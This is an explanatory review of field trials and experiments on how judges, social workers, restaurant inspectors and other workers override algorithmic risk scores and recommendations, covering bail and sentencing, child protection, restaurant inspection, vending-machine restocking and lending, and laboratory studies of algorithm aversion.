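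Across the whole city, judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were rearrested. The estimated rate if judges had released everyone is lower, at 14.7%. Together, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people in jail would have missed court or been rearrested if released, a lower rate than among the people judges did release. The 9% is very imprecise, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change it by about six percentage points. Releasing everyone would also have increased total misconduct by perhaps 170 cases a year, because about 1,950 more people would have been free.

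Angelova and colleagues found that 91% of judges still did worse than the city's points system when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. This weighting tests whether judges did worse only because they cared most about serious crimes and were willing to accept more missed court dates. A machine-learning model trained on the same facts would have outperformed the points system, cutting misconduct by a further 0.4 points, and 95% of judges did worse than that model.

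This method evaluates all of a judge's disagreements with the algorithm together, so it cannot separate the good overrides from the bad ones. A judge who does worse than the algorithm overall may still have been right about many defendants. The results for individual judges are also too noisy to give the city a reliable list of its best ones, but they reflect more than luck. If a judge's first half of cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's, the rate in the second half averaged about 0.7 points above it.

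### What the better judges did differently

To look for explanations, the researchers split the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained judges with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm. The stronger group contained everyone else, including some who probably did slightly worse than the algorithm. On average, the weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm, and the stronger judges lowered it by 1.5.

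The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, gender, race and party did not distinguish the two groups. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, although one characteristic may look significant by chance when researchers test this many. Inquest, a magazine about criminal justice, reports that New York judges who used to be police officers or prosecutors are more likely to detain people charged with violent felonies, where the law leaves judges the most discretion.

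The two groups did differ in how they used facts that the scores left out. Weaker judges were harsher than stronger ones on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is strongly related to risk. They were more lenient towards people charged with violence against an adult and people the pretrial officer had warned about, although both facts predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the stronger ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, addiction and what a defendant could afford to pay.

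Weaker judges also released fewer defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone free awaiting trial had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Their release rate fell by about 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so the difference between the groups is suggestive at best.

The judges also differed in the conditions they set. Weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score, while stronger judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems. If supervision and treatment keep people out of trouble, part of the stronger judges' advantage came from those conditions rather than from better choices about whom to release.

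If the city knew what the stronger judges noticed, it could add that information to the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues tried to find out by coding the extra facts in the reports, such as homelessness and the officer's warnings, and predicting each group's decisions from them. These predictions accounted for almost none of the stronger judges' 1.5-point advantage. Those judges seem to have private information, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, but nobody has yet identified it.

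### Young defendants in Virginia

Unlike bail judges, sentencing judges may lawfully consider punishment and blame as well as future crime. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines Virginia's introduction of risk scores for sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration, and they attributed much of this to judges pursuing aims other than preventing crime.

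The earlier version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), describes the system in detail. From July 2002, people facing jail or prison for drug, theft or fraud offences received a score for their risk of another felony conviction within three years. Virginia wanted to keep about a quarter of such offenders out of jail or prison. If the score was low enough, a ticked box on the front of the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative, such as probation. Judges could ignore it, and fewer than half of the people with a ticked box got the alternative. (Most cases ended in guilty pleas, so prosecutors often shaped these decisions too.)

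The box did affect sentencing. Defendants who only just qualified for it were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who only just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But sentences for people with high scores rose, which cancelled out these reductions. Shifting punishment from low scorers to high scorers should have prevented some crime, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it had.

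Defendants' youth explains much of why Virginia's judges departed from the risk assessment tool. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young people high scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do, and Virginia's judges were often lenient with young defendants who had high scores.

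Stevenson and Doleac then simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. In their 2024 article, they conclude that fewer people would have gone to jail or prison overall, but that young people would have received longer sentences. In the 2019 version, they compare defendants under 23 with older ones.

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | As judges actually used the tool | If judges had always followed it |
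|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | up 4 percentage points | up 15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | up 12% | up 53% |

Evaluating these overrides requires deciding how much less blame a 20-year-old deserves than a 40-year-old for the same theft, and a forecast of reoffending cannot determine that. This is another case of the omitted payoff problem, but here the judges' other aim, matching punishment to blame, is well known and openly defended.

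Other departures in Virginia were harder to justify. In the courts where the tool had the most influence, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences widened. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, but also because judges were more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score. The departures do not fully explain why the tool brought no gain in safety. Even the best model Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, so judges lost little predictive information by departing from the tool.

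Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to detain young defendants, whatever the law tells them to consider. If so, researchers may be mistaking deliberate leniency for bad prediction. Angelova and colleagues partly address this by also comparing judges with the algorithm within groups defined by age, race, education and the seriousness of the charge. A judge who is lenient with young people but predicts risk well should do well when the comparison is only among young defendants. In every group, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges may still have aims unrelated to these groupings, such as keeping a parent with their children. Bail law forbids judges to pursue such aims for their own sake, though many people would sympathise with a judge who did.

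### Re-election and blame

Judges who want to avoid blame and protect their careers also have a reason to be harsh, because only their mistaken releases come to light.

Judges may often be needlessly harsh when they override risk assessments. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues found that judges who usually followed recommendations to release freed more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did. Defendants reoffended at the same rate whichever kind of judge they came before. If the judges had similar caseloads, the stricter ones were jailing many people without making the public safer. But fear of blame cannot explain every override. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, nearly half of the overrides released someone the algorithm recommended detaining, which is the riskiest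 choice for a judge's reputation.

Elections provide a test because they make a visible mistake more damaging to a judge without changing the law or the defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compares bail judges who were up for re-election in competitive partisan contests with colleagues who were not. The online appendix lists 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 and 38 who did not, with almost identical caseloads. Over the whole period, both groups released about two thirds of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. Just before the election, the judges who were running became much more likely to detain such defendants, but they returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards.

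Misconduct hardly changed, but a real benefit could have been too small to detect. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of these cases. If judges detained an extra tenth of those defendants, that would be 2% of all defendants, and even if 30% of them would otherwise have misbehaved, the overall misconduct rate would fall by only 0.6 percentage points. Still, detaining these people would have been no more justified in October than in December, so at one time or the other the judges were probably deciding some cases with their own jobs in mind. Before the election, political pressure made judges follow the algorithm more often without making their decisions detectably more accurate, but an official who monitored only how often they followed it would have recorded an improvement.

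A recommendation can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a change in Kentucky, where judges could already learn whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk, but the method of calculating risk stayed the same. If judges used the algorithm only for information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions, because it contained no new information.

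Albright compared defendants who scored 13 points, the highest moderate score, with those who scored 14, the lowest high score. Before the law, neither group had a recommendation, and afterwards only the 13-point group did. Lenient decisions for that group rose by about 40% relative to the 14-point group. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cutoff.

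Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake. As Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state advised release. Officials who ignore a warning can face more blame. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail killed people, and critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

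The Kentucky results fit this account but do not prove it. Judges may have taken the recommendation as what the legislature wanted and felt a duty to respect it, or they may have followed it because overriding it meant giving a reason, though one as short as "flight risk" was enough. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* offers a more general theory in which people treat a recommendation as the default and are reluctant to depart from it, whatever the reason.

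Virginia's separate risk tool for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, yet the average sentence for rape became shorter after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. They call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after a prisoner whose crimes featured in attack advertisements in the 1980s. Several judges told them that judges face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

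*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial hearings, found that judges under public scrutiny cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. How often judges agree with a tool is therefore weak evidence of whether they believe it.

The cover that a recommendation gives judges does not always lead them to follow it. Before Kentucky's law, about 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores, but judges released only 32% of all defendants without money bail. Albright's uncorrected estimate for all low- and moderate-risk cases is a 50% increase, which would still have left judges demanding money in about half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The overall release rate rose by less, because many defendants had already been paying their bail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), full compliance would have raised the release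 rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only four, from 63% to 67%.

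## Field trials of algorithms with human discretion

In the court studies, researchers had to estimate what would have happened if judges had decided differently. In a field trial, researchers choose at random which cases come with an algorithm's advice, or which workers may override it, and compare the results. Child protection workers in one Colorado county seem to have made better decisions with a score they were free to ignore. Restaurant inspectors in Boston did not follow most of the advice that would have helped them find violations. In other trials, researchers changed the rules for overriding to test whether people could keep their good overrides and drop the bad ones.

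### An optional risk score in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties, which a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) identifies as Larimer County. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers reviewed new reports of suspected maltreatment. For each report, they heard the allegation read out, looked up the family's records and talked until everyone agreed whether to send an investigator. They decided to investigate about 30% of reports.

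The county's tool used the same 20-point scale as Allegheny's and also predicted removal from home. The chance of removal was under 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20. The score summarised the family's history with social services, nearly all of which workers could have looked up themselves. It took no account of the new allegation. A child with a long history would probably get a high score even if the new complaint did not describe abuse, while a child with no history might get a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. The teams therefore had information in every case that the tool did not use, and their training stressed this.

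Grimon and Mills randomly assigned households in a trial that covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Workers looked up every family in the tool, but it displayed scores only for families in the treatment group. Families that were reported again stayed in their original group. Teams did not have to use the tool, but their notes recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see one.

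Grimon and Mills tracked the children through statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report. The control group had 16.6 hospital admissions for injuries per 100 children and the treatment group had about 13.2, or 21% fewer. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% fewer admissions to 2% more.

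An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, including injuries, exposure to drugs and avoidable emergency visits, gave slightly stronger evidence (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had named the six outcomes before the trial but not how they would combine them, so the result could partly reflect a lucky choice of method, although all six moved in the right direction and other combinations gave similar results. The tool's occasional downtime allowed another check. Workers tried and failed to see the score for 11% of the treatment group, and those children fared much like the control group.

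The trial found no clear effect on how often people reported the children again or how often the county removed them from their homes. The county removed only about 2% of the children, so the trial could have missed a large effect on removals.

### Better choices among children with similar scores

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing differently among children with similar scores. The gain did not come from investigating more high-scoring children, since the total number of investigations stayed the same and the chance of an investigation barely depended on the score in either group.

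Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with the tool than in the control group. Neither set of children had been investigated at that point, so the difference suggests that teams with the tool were better at judging which children to leave alone. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the treatment group, compared with 6% in the control group, although the investigators did not see the tool's scores.

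If this explanation is right, the investigations must have prevented a good deal of harm. Random assignment gave both groups the same average danger at the start, so if the 70% of children not investigated were safer by 0.06 standard deviations, the 30% investigated must have been in more danger by about 0.14 (0.06 × 70 ÷ 30). But harm across the whole treatment group was 0.05 lower, which is only possible if the investigated children also ended up slightly better off than those investigated without the tool. The investigations would have had to remove all of their extra danger. That is a lot to expect when only about 3% of investigations led to foster care within 90 days, though all of these estimates are imprecise.

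It is less clear why the score helped. Grimon and Mills suggest that it saved workers from piecing together a family's history and left them more time to ask what had changed. Teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefit was concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. But the trial could not rule out that seeing any score at all simply reminded teams to think about the family's history.

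Two findings from earlier drafts no longer stand. One was that workers with the tool became less likely to investigate high-scoring children. Grimon and Mills traced this to 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings, where nobody consulted the tool. The other was that the gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others narrowed by a highly significant amount, but that significance resulted from an error in a statistical test. The estimated gaps still narrow in the 2026 version, but the changes are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The Allegheny review, written before this correction, reports that the trial, which included only 170 Black children, cut the gap between Black and white children in hospital admissions for injury by 56%.

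### The teams compared with the score alone

State law ruled out a third group in which decisions were based on the score alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated the best result that this approach could have achieved. They ranked the control group by score and imagined investigating the top 30%, the same share that the teams investigated. The table illustrates the method for 100 children, assuming that the teams' choices were unrelated to the score.

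| Decision | Children | How to estimate harm if the score had decided |
|---|---|---|
| Team and score both investigate | 9 | Use the actual outcome |
| Team and score both leave alone | 49 | Use the actual outcome |
| Team investigates, score would not | 21 | Use the actual outcome, as if the investigation had made no difference |
| Score would investigate, team does not | 21 | Subtract an assumed benefit from the actual harm |

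The third row favours the score, because it assumes that those 21 children would have been just as safe without an investigation. For the children in the last row, the estimated harm is

max(*y* − *R*, *H*),

where *y* is the harm in the child's hospital records, *R* is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and *H* is the lowest possible harm, meaning no relevant hospital visits. Nobody knows the true value of *R*, so Grimon and Mills tried a range. The floor *H* makes a big difference, because 57% of the children in the trial had no later hospital visit of any kind, and an investigation could not have improved on that.

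For any benefit below one standard deviation, the teams with the tool did better than this best case for the score alone. That limit is generous, at about twice the difference in harm between children who went into foster care and those who did not. But the teams' lead was within the margin of error. The trial is fairly good evidence that free discretion did not cancel the score's value, and only weak evidence that people with the score would do better than the score alone.

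Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should have required investigations at the highest scores, much as Allegheny does by default. Among children who scored 20 but whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was nearly 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, but only 0.1 with it. A compulsory rule might have protected some of these children before teams had the tool, but teams with the tool were already finding most of those in danger. Deciding by score alone would also have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did on their own.

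### Other child protection trials

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors were deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny, and for a random selection of cases they saw a risk score alongside the usual records. With the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for lower-risk children. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

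The size of this benefit is hard to compare with Colorado's. New reports of maltreatment did not fall detectably in the Colorado trial, and Grimon and Mills consider them a noisy measure because they depend on who happens to see the child. Part of the fall in Northampton may follow directly from the extra placements, since a child in foster care no longer lives with the family that people were reporting. The placements could still have protected children if those homes were dangerous.

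Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran another trial in Douglas County, Colorado, but it could not show whether children benefited. They assigned the tool to teams by day, so a family reported twice might have a score one time but not the other. Most reports concerned families who had been reported before, which made it harder to compare outcomes with and without the tool, and the pandemic disrupted the trial. As Grimon and Mills explain, the trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on later outcomes. According to the Allegheny review, the tool cut the time spent on each report by about 5%, and workers relied on the score less when they had better information.

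Recordings of the Douglas County meetings suggest why any effect may have been small. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed discussions of 207 reports, some with a score and some without. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or did not account for context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and they found no sign that workers objected to such tools on principle.

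The recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, so workers may have used it differently later. Counting decisions that visibly follow a score could also miss the kind of benefit Grimon and Mills found, where teams made better choices without investigating more high-scoring children.

In a large western county, the computer system could display scores only in morning meetings, which created something close to a trial. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared morning and afternoon decisions using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. When teams had the score, they investigated fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a less intrusive type of investigation. They did not change how they handled higher-risk reports, and the effects faded over time.

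The benefit in Larimer County might have faded too. Grimon and Mills found similar reductions in harm for children first reported in each of the first three quarters of their trial, but none for children first reported in the last quarter. They think this may only be because those children had had less time to appear in hospital records. Finding out would require a longer study.

### Boston's restaurant inspectors

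In February and March 2016, Boston tested two algorithms for choosing which restaurants to inspect. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, found that both predicted health violations better than the inspectors did, but inspectors often overrode them and gained little by doing so. A 2019 draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues), names the city. A later draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues), gives more detailed figures.

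The city had 20 to 30 inspectors, who were supposed to visit every restaurant in their area at least twice a year but reached only 40% of them. Before each of four two-week periods, the inspectors ranked restaurants in the order they intended to visit them. The simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The complex one, a random forest, averaged the predictions of many decision trees and also used data from the review website Yelp.

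The city then gave each inspector a list that mixed the top choices from all three rankings in random order, and asked them to work down the list. The city told them that its data team had added some restaurants likely to have violations, but did not mention algorithms.

The researchers counted violation points instead of using a simple hit rate. A minor fault such as a building defect scored 1 point, a critical violation scored 2, and a risk of food-borne illness such as poor refrigeration scored 5. The table covers restaurants that appeared in the top 20 of only one ranking.

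| Ranking | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average violation points per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Complex algorithm | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

Inspectors skipped more than 70% of the algorithms' choices, compared with 42% of their own. They skipped some for lack of time, since they visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists. But the lists were in random order, so lack of time alone would have led them to skip about the same share from each ranking.

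The inspectors visited 228 of the restaurants in the table and found about 1,830 violation points. By a rough estimate from these figures, they would have found about 1,550 if they had chosen all 228 themselves, and about 2,570 if they had visited all 205 of the algorithms' choices and only 23 of their own. They therefore got a little over a quarter of the possible gain from the algorithms, and the overrides lost the rest.

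The highest figure assumes that the algorithms' unvisited choices had as many violations as the visited ones. Nobody knows whether they did, which is the selective labels problem again. If inspectors could tell which of the algorithms' choices were clean and skipped those, the overrides missed fewer violations than this estimate suggests. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors had not favoured the restaurants that the algorithms ranked highest, but this check would not detect inspectors who picked out the dirtier restaurants using knowledge that the algorithms lacked.

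When asked afterwards why they had departed from the lists, inspectors most often said that the algorithms ignored distance. The records give little support to this explanation, because inspectors often passed over a restaurant the algorithms had chosen that was closer than the one they visited next. They also did no better at reaching overdue restaurants, the most popular restaurants or those with the most serious violations. In the published version, Kim and colleagues accept that inspectors were partly pursuing other aims, but report that the inspectors did not achieve those aims substantially better overall.

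These checks leave out at least one aim an inspector might have, which is to avoid targeting restaurants that serve ethnic cuisine. According to the 2019 draft, the algorithms were more likely to pick these restaurants, and some inspection departments are sensitive about targeting them. An inspector who passed over these restaurants for that reason would be another example of the omitted payoff problem, although there is no evidence that any did.

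Glaeser and colleagues think the inspectors may have trusted their own rules of thumb, such as expecting more violations at older businesses. The restaurants that inspectors chose were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 3.2 for the simple algorithm's choices and 1.7 for the complex one's. In the 2019 draft, the researchers suggested algorithm aversion as a possible reason, but in the later draft they consider it unlikely because the city had not told inspectors that an algorithm was involved. The pilot was not designed to test either explanation.

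Boston continued to explore targeting for a few years, then went back to its old system, which was based only on required inspections and complaints. Other departments had similar difficulties. The later draft describes interviews with 29 departments, all of which left the final choice to inspectors. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used them.

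### Trials that changed the rules for overriding

Boston's inspectors could ignore the algorithms as often as they liked. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a limit on overrides at a Chinese company that used an AI system to decide how to restock its more than 59,000 vending machines. They randomly assigned 553 workers to three groups. The first could not override the system, the second could do so freely, and the third could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine.

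Unrestricted overrides cut the stock in the machines by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. If a machine held 1,000 yuan of stock, sold 3,000 yuan of goods a month and made a 30% profit on sales, unrestricted overrides would reduce its stock by about 20 yuan and its monthly profit by about 11 yuan. The lost profit would outweigh the benefit of holding less stock unless much of the extra stock would have gone to waste.

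With the limit of two, workers cut stock by 1.28% without harming sales. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to workers saving their overrides for the products where they would do most good. Allowing fewer overrides would have reduced the damage even if workers had chosen no better than before. But the limit preserved about two thirds of the cut in stock (1.28 ÷ 1.95), so without better choices, about two thirds of the lost sales should also have remained, a loss of roughly 0.8%. The absence of a loss supports the idea that workers chose better, as does the researchers' estimate of how the overrides affected individual products. Experienced workers benefited most, perhaps because they knew more about what sells where.

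A limit on overrides suits tasks where each mistake is small and a worker handles many similar items at once. Workers could make two overrides on each machine, regardless of how many they had used on others. In child protection, a daily limit could force a worker to follow the score in a case where the danger was obvious, only because several unusual cases that morning had used up the overrides.

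Lenders have tried making overrides more selective by showing people the algorithm's reasons. Tian Lu of Arizona State University described one such field experiment, *The Power of Disagreement*, in an interview for the ASU News article *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The article's introduction says that loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI's recommendations. Lu explains more specifically that the experiment varied whether officers could see the main factors behind a recommendation, and that seeing them improved the officers' overrides.

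Seeing the reasons helped officers notice recommendations that did not fit the factors behind them, though it did not make them disagree much more often. For example, the algorithm might recommend refusing a loan although most of the factors it highlighted were favourable. Officers who overrode the algorithm in such cases were much more likely to be right. The algorithm was already very accurate, so the improvement came from a small number of corrections. Lu says that too much disagreement made decisions worse.

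The main benefit was that lenders refused fewer people who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who defaulted. Lu does not explain in the interview how the researchers overcame the selective labels problem, which is that repayment cannot be observed for refused applicants.

Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a related experiment with a large Asian microloan company. The experiment examined the machine's explanations and the amount of information available to loan assessors. Assessors made the best decisions when they had both the explanations and a lot of information, and this combination also reduced gender bias. Explanations may therefore be of limited use to people who have little other information to check them against.

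### Possible reasons for the different results

A trial gives its best evidence about what researchers randomized. The child protection trials randomized access to a score, so they can show whether the score helped but not which features of the setting made it helpful. The table lists several features that might lead to better overrides and where researchers have tested them.

| Feature | Random tests | Other evidence |
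|---|---|---|
| Information the algorithm lacks | Radiology | Small-business lending, child protection |
| Group discussion | None | Comparison of larger and smaller teams in Colorado |
| A limit on overrides | Vending machines | None |
| Seeing the algorithm's reasons | Lending | None |
| Feedback on past overrides | None | None |

Some direct evidence supports the idea that people contribute useful information that the algorithm lacks. In an experiment with professional radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, but that contextual information unavailable to the AI did. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found a similar pattern in a small-business lender's records. Loan officers added more to profits when they collected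 and used "soft" information, which is hard to put into figures, and less when they were tired or averse to algorithms, or had interests that conflicted with the company's. These conditions were not randomly assigned, so other differences between officers or loans could explain part of the pattern.

Grimon and Mills think private information mattered in Colorado too, because workers knew exactly what the score left out. They suggest that giving an algorithm less data may sometimes help people use it well. But the tool that Haim and Vaithianathan studied also left out the current allegation, and its effects were modest and short-lived, so private information may be necessary for good overrides but does not guarantee them.

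The same comparison casts doubt on group discussion as a sufficient explanation. Colleagues can question a hasty override, and Boston's inspectors made their own choices without that check. But the workers in Douglas County and in Haim and Vaithianathan's study also decided in teams. Within the Colorado trial, the score seemed to reduce harm more in larger teams, but the difference was within the margin of error, and team sizes were not randomly assigned.

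Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, found in a field experiment at a large European savings bank that giving a banker the final say over AI-generated investment advice did not lower its quality. The vending machine result is therefore good evidence for limiting overrides where they are doing damage, but not for limiting them everywhere.

Feedback is the least tested of these ideas. Boston's inspectors learned how many violations there were at the restaurants they visited but not at the ones they skipped, so they could not easily discover that the algorithms' choices were usually worse offenders. Social workers rarely have access to the hospital records that would show which children later came to harm. Boston could have told its inspectors every two weeks how their choices compared with the algorithms'. This might not have helped, because laboratory experiments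 have found that seeing an algorithm make mistakes can put people off using it, even when it is more accurate than they are.

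## Experiments and surveys on why people reject accurate algorithms

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on how people react when an algorithm makes mistakes. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers and predicted past students' class percentiles from details such as test scores and work experience. The researchers had built a statistical model that used the same details.

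One group made 15 practice predictions and saw the right answer after each. A second group watched the model make 15 predictions, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's predictions, compared with $1.38 by using their own. But those who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than those who had not. Three more experiments had the same result. In one, participants chose between the model's predictions and another participant's. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

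Most people who saw both sets of practice predictions (610 of 741) saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its predictions, although in the smaller airline experiment this difference could have been due to chance.

People seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among participants who had not seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. Participants' confidence in their own predictions was around 2.6 whether or not they had seen their own mistakes.

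The admissions model was not very accurate, however. It missed by about 22 percentiles on average, and the participants missed by about 27. If the students' percentiles were evenly spread, answering "50" every time would miss by an average of 25. People who saw the model perform therefore had reason to be disappointed, but not to prefer their own guesses.

The airline model was much better, missing by about four places out of 50, while always choosing the middle rank would miss by 12.5. The airline experiments are therefore a better test of whether people reject a good model, and the effect was noticeably weaker in them. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger one, with 1,036 people, because some similar earlier studies had produced weaker results.

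### Adjustable forecasts

Participants in the 2015 experiments also compared the two forecasters. They tended to think algorithms were better at weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. This suggested that people might accept a model more readily if they could step in when it seemed wrong.

The same researchers tested this idea in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). In the first experiment, 288 people predicted school students' percentiles on a maths test, after learning that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

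People chose a forecasting model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In an online experiment with 816 people, 71% chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to ten percentiles and 68% when they could adjust them by up to two, compared with 47% when they could not adjust them at all. People who could adjust the model's forecasts made better forecasts, mainly because more of them used the model.

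The kind of limit did matter. In the airline task, one group could change ten of the model's 20 forecasts by as much as they liked. In that group, 77% chose to use the model, but the group's forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who had to accept or reject the model unchanged. Chinese vending machine workers did well under a similar cap on the number of overrides, perhaps because they had information about their machines that the system lacked; the people in the airline task had no such information.

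*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bike rentals. Some participants also saw graphs of how the model used information such as temperature and time of day. Letting people adjust the model's predictions again made a large difference, but showing them the graphs did not. Among those who saw the graphs, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of the others. The study may have missed a small benefit from the graphs; the researchers estimated that they would have needed nearly 1,300 people to detect one reliably.

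| Experiment | Chose the model when they could not adjust it | Chose the model when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, maths results (laboratory) | 32% | 73–76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, airline passengers (online) | 47% | 75–77% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, maths results (online) | 47% | 68–71% |
| Bohlen and colleagues, bike rentals (online) | 51% | 74% |

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a much smaller effect, but they offered people a different choice. Their 292 participants, students at a technical university in Zurich, predicted maths results with advice from either an algorithm or another person. Both sources gave almost identical advice, and the researchers told participants that the two were equally accurate. Participants preferred the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept the advice unchanged, and 7 percentage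 points more often when they could adjust it.

The adjustments made the predictions less accurate. In the earlier experiments, letting people adjust the algorithm's forecasts had improved results because it led them to rely less on their own, much worse forecasts. Here the alternative was equally good advice, so choosing the algorithm more often did not offset the accuracy lost through the adjustments.

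Participants were also less likely to correct the advice when its errors were large, and they made smaller changes when they did, Sele and Chugunova report in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs). One likely reason is that the largest errors involved students whose short profiles were misleading, which would have affected the participants' judgment as well as the algorithm's predictions. If so, an overseer who sees only the data the algorithm used will be least useful when the algorithm's errors are largest.

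### Preference for algorithmic advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often give more weight to advice from algorithms than to advice from other people. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. On average, those who thought the estimate came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people.

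The results were similar when people predicted which songs would be popular and whether two strangers would find each other attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics, mostly from a mailing list for judgement and decision-making researchers, to guess the outcome of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected people to trust the algorithm less.

The 2015 and 2019 findings are compatible. In the 2015 study, people who had watched the model make mistakes were averse to it, while those who had not watched it either preferred it or had no clear preference. In the 2019 study, Logg and colleagues told people nothing about the algorithm's past errors.

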